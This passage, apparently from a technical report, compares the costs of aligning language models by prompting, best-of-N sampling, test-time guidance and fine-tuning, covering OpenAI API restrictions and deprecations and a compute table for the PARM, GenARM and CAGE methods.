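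By late 2026, OpenAI's interface had restricted access to token probabilities and the temperature setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both from their requests unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Luna and some other models, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Those two models therefore don't provide token probabilities, and a developer who uses best-of-N with Astra can't raise the temperature to get more varied candidates.

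Fine-tuning through OpenAI's self-service platform is also ending. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page states that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and that active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI also scheduled the old base models davinci-002 and babbage-002 to shut down on September 28, 2026, along with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, one of the models that weak-to-strong search had improved.

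Outsiders can therefore still use the methods in the first row of the table with OpenAI's newest models, but these models are already aligned, so the methods can only adjust them. In practice, developers who want to align a base model need one with open weights. They can then use any method in the table if they have enough hardware to run it.

### When each type is cheaper

For a service with few users, the cheapest option is usually an existing aligned model with a suitable prompt. If only a base model is available, URIAL costs almost nothing to set up, and best-of-N can use idle GPU capacity. Training is hard to justify when the service may never reach the break-even point.

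Prompts and small guides also suit preferences that change often. A company that changes its rules on medical advice every month can edit a prompt in minutes, while a fine-tuned model might need new data, another training run and another round of safety tests. The company should still test a new prompt, but it can restore the old one immediately if the new one causes problems.

A method with adjustable weights can serve many users who want different things without training a model for each. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) reports the compute requirements of three such methods on one A100 GPU, in a test of balancing competing safety-related goals.

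| Method | Training | Seconds per prompt | Hours for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARM, one adapter for all goals | 1.6 hours | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| GenARM, two adapters | 3.2 hours | 22.3 | 6.2 |
| CAGE, reusing GenARM's adapters | None extra | 67.0 | 18.6 |

CAGE, the paper's proposed method, gave better trade-offs between the goals but took three times as long as GenARM. Training a separate adapter for each of 10,000 users, at 1.6 hours each, would take 16,000 GPU-hours, whereas these methods can serve all of them by changing a few weights. But GenARM uses as much GPU time to answer about 520 prompts as to train both its adapters.

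For heavy use with stable preferences, training the large model is usually cheaper, because the trained model needs only one answer per question and no helper. A developer can also use best-of-N to prepare the training data, as Meta did for Llama 2, and so generate the discarded answers only once. Nudging can stay competitive for longer because it adds so little to the cost of each answer. In the example above, a service with a million questions a day would take 141 days to reach the break-even point.
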